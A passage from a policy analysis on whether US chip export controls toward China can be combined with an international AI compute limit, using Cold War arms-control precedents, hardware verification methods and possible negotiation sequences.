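Multiple warheads are a clearer case because the country that was ahead chose not to agree to a limit. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia article, says the United States had them ready to deploy five years before the Soviet Union. Outside experts and some officials proposed a complete ban, but Nixon and Kissinger rejected it. Kienenger, in *Diverting the Arms Race*, argues that they were gambling on these missiles to restore American superiority, and that they miscalculated. In May 1972, the *Special SALT Briefing Notes* already warned officials to expect the criticism that Moscow could catch up in multiple warheads while Washington could not catch up in launchers. By the end of the decade, the Americans were worried about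 the threat Soviet multiple warheads posed to their own silos.

A country may therefore expect its lead to shrink and still not reach an early agreement. Moscow ignored one offer, and Washington preferred to use its lead in multiple warheads while it lasted. The Trump administration may do the same, particularly if it shares Bessent's view that Chinese chipmakers are many years behind. The case for settling early is much stronger if Lind and Mastanduno are right that technology controls weaken with time.

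### Other conditions that have changed

Lind and Mastanduno, like Galeev and Sastry, compare the Cold War with the present mainly to judge whether export controls can work. The same facts bear on whether Washington could combine controls with a compute limit.

| Condition | Cold War | United States and China | Are the two policies more compatible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier unity | Allies decided together against a shared military threat | Washington bargains with each supplier separately | Less |
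| Trade | The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10% of CoCom members' trade | China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan | Somewhat more |
| Ability to absorb and make technology | Poor in most Soviet industries | Strong, and improving in chips | More, but a limit becomes harder to enforce |
| Power to retaliate | Very little | Large, through critical minerals | Less so far, though it could protect a bargain |

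**Supplier unity.** CoCom's decisions applied to all its members at once, but Washington now often announces controls before its partners do. Chinese firms have used the delay to stockpile chips, chemicals and lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. South Korean firms cut their exports of advanced chips to comply with American rules, but as of 2025 their government had passed no chip controls of its own. If suppliers were allowed to sell up to a ceiling, someone would have to add up their sales, and no committee exists to do that.

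The allies might welcome the extra business, but they dislike deals that Washington makes without them. In the Texas National Security Review's *Cold War Lessons for Export Controls Against China*, a podcast interview, Mastanduno describes their anger when Washington told them to restrict exports and then offered to loosen its own controls in return for minerals and soybean purchases. But almost every chip factory in the world uses some American equipment or design software, so American law reaches much of the supply even where allies have no controls, which partly makes up for this disunity.

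The West sold the Soviet bloc so little that wider access to Western goods was a modest reward for signing a treaty. China trades far more with the countries that make chips and chip-making machines, so negotiators have more to exchange. Exporters in those countries also have more to gain from an agreement that reopens the market. The head of the South Korean chipmaker SK Hynix has said that his company could not recover from losing China. Pressure from exporters could help governments reach an agreement, but it could also lead them to relax controls without getting a limit in return.

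The Soviet Union wasted much of the computing equipment it obtained. Galeev and Sastry found that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourism agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee would all pursue the same IBM computer. Chinese companies and local governments have also stockpiled AI chips inefficiently, but Chinese firms are far better than Soviet ones were at learning from foreign technology, and they recruit engineers from the world's leading chip companies. SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, has made advanced chips on older lithography machines, though a smaller share of them work. One expert estimated in 2023 that a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more of the weaker chips then on sale to match 1,000 of Nvidia's best, which is expensive but something a rich company or government can afford.

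Lind and Mastanduno suggest that the controls may even speed up Chinese innovation by making chips scarce. Their main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that in January 2025 released a model that rivalled American ones despite being trained on fewer and less advanced chips. The example shows that Chinese developers adapt well, but not that they would have made less progress with more chips.

As China makes more of its own chips, Washington gives up less by relaxing export denial, and the two countries move closer to the rough parity that helped SALT I. But Washington also loses the ability to enforce a ceiling by cutting off sales. It would then have to rely entirely on verification, as it did with Soviet silos.

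Mastanduno says that China, unlike the Soviet Union, "can hit back." China supplies most of the world's graphite, antimony, germanium and gallium, and has repeatedly restricted exports of such minerals in response to American controls. In principle, this power could make a compute agreement more stable. If Washington stopped selling chips after China had accepted a ceiling, Beijing could stop selling minerals, so it would have less reason to fear a repeat of January 1980.

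So far, however, Beijing has used minerals to get chips without accepting a limit, as it did with the H20 in 2025. As long as this works, Beijing has little reason to accept a limit in exchange for chips.

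## How do current proposals combine chip controls with compute limits?

Most proposals for limiting compute depend more on knowing where AI chips are than on withholding them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a registry of chip locations, but only three include export controls on AI chips.

Export denial would also have a different target than it did under CoCom. Koopmanschap and Barten describe an arrangement they consider technically sufficient, in which members would normally refuse to send chips or chip-making machines to anyone outside the monitoring system. The Soviet Union remained under embargo after it signed arms treaties, but China could end this kind of denial by joining the monitoring system.

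### Chips as a reward for oversight

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" based on a rule in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. That rule bars parties from exporting nuclear material or processing equipment to states that fail to meet the International Atomic Energy Agency's safeguards. Under the proposed agreement, members would refuse to sell large quantities of the most advanced chips to any state until a new International AI Agency found it compliant.

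Members would build the agreement in four phases:

1. Give every advanced chip a unique identifier and record its owners in a registry, which could begin with reports from six companies.
2. Hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip, and audit suppliers at random.
3. Require security features on the chips, such as a way to confirm their location.
4. Withhold chips from states outside the agency.

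The first three phases would mainly make existing export controls work better, and Belfield thinks governments can put off deciding on the fourth.

Under the agreement's safeguards, governments would examine training runs above a threshold (10²⁶ operations when Belfield wrote) and could eventually refuse to allow them. The agreement would not by itself cap a country's compute, so a country with good oversight could keep buying chips. Members could, however, add a cap to the safeguards, and access to chips would then be a reward for staying under it.

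Belfield expected the agency to start without China because of general antagonism, Chinese objections to the chip controls and American fears of espionage. Belfield answered the charge that the agreement would be hostile to China by arguing that it would at least offer China a way to regain access. But Belfield also wrote that the agreement would help keep China from competing at the cutting edge of AI. China would have little reason to accept inspections if it expected to stay behind anyway.

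### What inspectors could check

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give a different reason for combining the policies. Export controls concentrate chips in fewer countries, so fewer governments have to accept monitoring for a limit to work. That would make denial and limits complements. But Scher and Thiergart also point out that an agreement may be unnecessary, at least for a while, if strong export controls and good security preserve the American lead. In that case, denial would make a limit less valuable.

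*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on AI chips. The table combines some of those ratings with findings from the other two papers.

| What a verifier needs to know | Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips a declared site holds | Physical inspection | Usable now | The host must admit inspectors |
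| Whether large undeclared sites exist | Satellite images and power records | Usable now | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Where new chips go | Registry that starts at the factory | Near-term | It misses chips sold earlier |
| Which country a chip is in | Timed replies to distant servers | Near-term in software | A stolen key lets another device reply |
| How much computing a chip has done | Meter on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |
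| What a training run involved | Cryptographic record of the training | Needs research | No efficient, provably secure method |

The location check relies on the speed of light. A server sends a coded challenge to a chip and times the reply. If the reply takes t seconds, the chip can be no farther away than

d = c × t / 2

where c is about 300,000 kilometres per second. A reply within 10 milliseconds therefore puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow reply proves little, because networks add delays of their own, so the system needs several dozen servers to be sure of having one nearby. Ansari cites an estimate that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

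Hidden sites are harder to deal with. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most unconcealed data centres with computing power equal to at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips. A site of 10,000 H100s uses about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment, while a site of 100 fits in a 12-metre container. If a government hides its data centres, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out undetected sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

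How much this matters depends on the limit. Four of the eight proposals would ban training runs above a set size, ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. Belfield puts the training of OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. The next table shows how long a hidden site would take to reach three of these limits, assuming each H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second during training, about 40% of its peak.

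| Size of hidden site | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 10 months | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 10 months |

A government could break the lowest limit within a month at a site too small for satellites to identify. To break the highest limit in a reasonable time, it would need a site that is difficult to hide, or several smaller sites working together. Ansari reports that companies have already trained fairly small models using sites on different continents, linked by ordinary internet connections.

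The limit would also have to fall over time. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to about a third each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁷ operations today would need 10²⁵ in a little over four years.

Tracking chips from the factory is better than searching for the buildings that house them. Only a few companies make the most advanced chips, their memory and the machines that print them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research group Epoch AI, which linked 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest and leave about a million unaccounted for, which would put a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

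Inspectors who have located a chip still need to know how it is being used. Scher and Thiergart suggest that operators declare how they used their chips and let inspectors re-run a sample of the work, to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden training run. But the re-run needs a data centre that both governments trust, and building one could take years because each government would worry about hidden flaws in the hardware. A simpler option is to restrict the connections between groups of chips, so that the chips can answer users' questions but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this needs only minor changes to existing technology, although advances in training over slow connections would make the restriction less effective.

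Ansari estimates that the more advanced tools will take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. By then, manufacturing may no longer be concentrated enough for governments to require them. Ansari expects that concentration to end between about 2032 and 2036. An agreement signed sooner would have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras and records. Scher and Thiergart believe such access can often make up for missing technology, but only if governments want an agreement badly enough to grant it.

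Work on export denial could supply some of the tools for verifying compute limits. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, examine ways to check where exported chips are, who uses them and for what. They chose methods that could be ready in about a year and suggest that these could also help monitor future agreements. In April 2026 Congress was considering the Chip Security Act, which, according to Chatham House, would require companies to verify that AI chips stay in authorised places.

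This is the best-supported reason to think the policies are complements, but it is incomplete. Washington can learn about exported chips from the records kept for American export controls, but Beijing can't use those records to learn about chips in the United States, which has far more of them. A treaty would need records that both governments could check, and Washington has no reason to create those for export denial alone.

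### Leverage and penalties

Chip controls can give Washington bargaining leverage only if Beijing wants them lifted, and there is good evidence that it does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* reports that Chinese companies and leaders repeatedly describe the controls as the biggest constraint on the country's AI development. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Chinese delegation came to the 2024 Geneva talks hoping to get the controls lifted.

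Using that leverage would mean selling chips, which many supporters of the controls oppose. The Carnegie commentary says Washington should reject any deal that trades chips for Chinese safety commitments. If American officials take that advice, the controls may still slow China down, but officials can't offer to relax them in exchange for a compute limit.

Chatham House doubts that chip controls will provide lasting leverage. It argues that Chinese developers are adapting to scarce hardware and that both the Biden and Trump administrations were wrong to treat chips as a permanent asset to restrict or trade. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, disagrees. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*, he says the controls become more punishing as the best models need more chips. The interviewer,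 Sebastian Mallaby, puts Chinese models only three to six months behind American ones.

Leverage in a negotiation depends on how much better Chinese AI would be with more chips, so a small gap does not prove that the leverage is weak. The complaints of Chinese companies support McGuire on this point. But Beijing's decision to block the H200 suggests that it will sometimes give up chips now to build its own industry.

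Denial could also punish a country that breaks an agreement. Suppose that breaking it is worth G, that inspectors would detect the breach with probability p, and that a country they catch would lose access to chips worth L. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × L > G

If inspectors would catch half of all breaches, the threat of losing access to chips deters cheating only if that access is worth more than twice the gain from cheating. Tracking raises the chance of detection (p), and selling more chips raises the value of the access that could be lost (L), so tracking and penalties strengthen each other. But if Washington already withholds every chip it could threaten to withhold, L is zero, and it can use denial to punish a breach only after an agreement has relaxed the controls.

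Belfield thinks the threat would be strong because chips go out of date too quickly for buyers to stockpile them. But the chips a country already has would keep working. McGuire says ending chip exports would take a few years to have full effect, whereas an American cloud company could cut off remote users at once. Washington restricted remote access in November 2026. If it negotiated a compute limit, it could offer to restore that access before offering to sell chips, because it could quickly cut off access again.

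Penalties tied to chip sales could take effect faster if engineers designed chips that had to renew a digital licence. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. Many countries would refuse to depend on a licensing system that Washington controlled. Some researchers have suggested giving several governments joint control of it, but nobody has worked out the details.

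### Domestic chips, distrust and frozen leads

Chip controls may encourage China to make more of its own chips, which American sales records would not cover. Scher and Thiergart recommend tighter export controls to prepare for verification, but warn that these could speed up China's chip supply. Ansari cites a mathematical model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's innovation, while very loose ones allow persistent evasion. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a milder response, in which Chinese developers faced higher costs because of the controls and adapted by using permitted chips, more efficient models and better software.

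Belfield replies that the existing controls already create this incentive, and that China was still years or even decades from making its own advanced chips. This reply defends adding an agreement to the controls, but it does not show that the controls make an agreement easier.

Inspectors could count Chinese chips at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody can currently build a secret factory for the most advanced AI chips, because it would be too large and complex. Chinese chips would therefore be hard to count only if Beijing kept inspectors out. Even so, Washington could not require tracking features on those chips. Controls on chip-making machines cause less of this problem than controls on finished chips, because they slow Chinese production directly.

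*AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, The Strategist, raises the problem of distrust. It distinguishes two kinds of containment. One keeps key technology from a rival, as the October 2022 controls do. The other keeps a dangerous technology under control everywhere, which requires China's help. The article calls it "an unlikely proposition" that Washington could get that help while targeting China.

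The talks of 2026 have not tested this claim, because they do not cover a compute limit.

Chinese commentary is divided. An essay on the website China-US Focus argues that Western governments expect rules and transparency to build trust, while Chinese officials more often see trust as a condition for cooperating at all. On that view, inspections cannot solve the problem, because Beijing would have to trust Washington before accepting them. But the essay adds that AI is changing this reasoning, because an AI system that escaped control could harm people in many countries. An analysis by a Fudan University research centre calls the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. According to the analysis, the May 2026 summit was valuable for developing a shared understanding of "bottom lines" rather than for settling existing differences.

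Supporters of verification reply that governments need it because they distrust each other. The Soviet Union resisted inspections for decades but accepted them in the INF Treaty, despite distrust and the embargo. INF inspectors, however, checked that missiles were gone, whereas AI inspectors would work inside data centres that companies and armed forces still used.

Beijing may also see a compute limit as a way to freeze the American lead. Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, is quoted in the unsigned article *MAD problem* as saying that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The article also reports a fear in China that American AI companies use safety concerns to control the technology.

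Some American critics fear that compute limits would help China. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) say China wants limits because it is behind and would gain if everyone else slowed down. Both this fear and China's can be reasonable, because a proportional cut would preserve the American lead, while an equal ceiling would erode it. Letting China buy chips up to the ceiling would ease the Chinese fear but confirm the American one.

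### Reasons to keep the policies apart

MacCarthy and Schonander want the AI talks to stay an exchange of technical advice in which neither government makes its actions depend on the other's. They oppose both trading better chips for Chinese restraint and using safety talks to hold back Chinese AI. They think red lines might become possible after the two countries have rebuilt some trust.

McGuire agrees that the talks should not cover export controls but wants the talks to achieve more. MacCarthy and Schonander quote McGuire as calling for agreements that would put "some constraints" on Chinese AI development and "modest constraints" on American AI. McGuire would tighten the controls at the same time and does not think this rules out cooperation on safety. In effect, this treats the two policies as independent, a view that is contested. Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor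 Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue* describes some experts who think a dialogue requires the United States to keep or tighten the controls and others who think it requires loosening them.

*AI Dialogue with China*, from the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, supports talks but opposes any binding agreement. It expects an AI agreement to fail in ways similar to two earlier treaties, because nobody can measure AI capability as navies measured tonnage. Japan left the Washington Naval Treaty system in 1934 and built freely, while the other navies had spent years planning around the limits. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built a huge biological weapons programme.

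The Soviet case is a strong warning against signing a limit without verification, but it is weak evidence about agreements that include inspections, because the convention had no inspection system. Belfield recalls that American drug companies lobbied against one in the 1990s to protect trade secrets. The tonnage argument is weaker, since most of these proposals would count chips or computing operations rather than capability. Inspectors can make those counts, although they are imperfect and become less informative as algorithms improve.

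Dodge and Hochberg, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, another American think tank, reject arms control for AI altogether. They expect China to cheat while American law makes American companies comply. They also argue that the same AI model can draft a legal brief or a fraudulent email without any change that an inspector could see. They want Washington to deny China chips, cloud access, software and expertise, and to press its allies to do the same.

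Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors and ceilings cannot deal with computing time, yet they want the government to police chips and cloud computing much more strictly, which requires many of the same records. But export denial can be useful even if it leaks, and Washington can enforce much of it without China's consent, while a limit needs inspectors in China and could fail because of one large breach. They cite estimates that the West will keep its hold on key technologies for five to ten years, in a section that they say an AI model largely wrote.

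Chatham House comes closest to combining chip controls with compute limits without a treaty with China. It recommends that the United States and its partners supplement their export controls with compute thresholds, checks on cloud customers and limits on the use of AI models. A rival would find it harder to get around several restrictions than one. But these thresholds would be another form of denial, since China would have no part in setting them.

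### Three possible sequences

Washington could tighten denial first, then build tracking systems and negotiate later, as in Belfield's four phases. This depends on American leverage lasting until the tracking systems are ready. On Ansari's estimates, tools begun in 2026 would be in wide use between late 2031 and 2034, leaving little or no time to spare if the manufacturing advantage ended in 2032. The approach also assumes that Washington would still want a deal after its lead had grown. If the controls worked as well as McGuire hopes, American leaders might see even less reason to accept a limit.

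The two governments could agree on a compute limit first and leave the chip controls as they are, much as the superpowers signed SALT I while CoCom's export controls stayed in place. This assumes that each government fears what the other might build, or what AI might do on its own, enough to accept a limit without getting chips or keeping a lead in return. It would be hard to win support in Washington for an equal national ceiling, because at first only the United States would have to cut its compute. It would be easier to win support for a high limit on single training runs, because neither government would have to give up chips it already owned and existing methods could detect a large breach.

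**A phased exchange.** The governments could also relax denial and tighten limits in small steps. One version might look like this:

| Step | China | United States | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declares its large data centres | Declares its own and restores some remote access | Satellite images and power records |
| 2 | Admits inspectors to count chips | Admits inspectors and licenses some better chips | Inspections and a shared registry |
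| 3 | Accepts a limit and opens its chip factories to inspectors | Accepts the same limit and sells chips up to an agreed number | Records of chip use and repeated samples of work |

Remote access comes first because Washington can withdraw it quickly, while chips stay in China after a deal collapses. Beijing faces a similar problem, because it cannot take back what inspectors learn about its data centres. The exchange therefore assumes that each step is worth taking even if the next one never happens. It also requires Washington to keep its chip policy steady for several years and to accept a trade of chips for restraint, which MacCarthy and Schonander reject, as does the Carnegie Endowment. However, the H20 deal of 2025 suggests that Washington accepts some trades involving chips.
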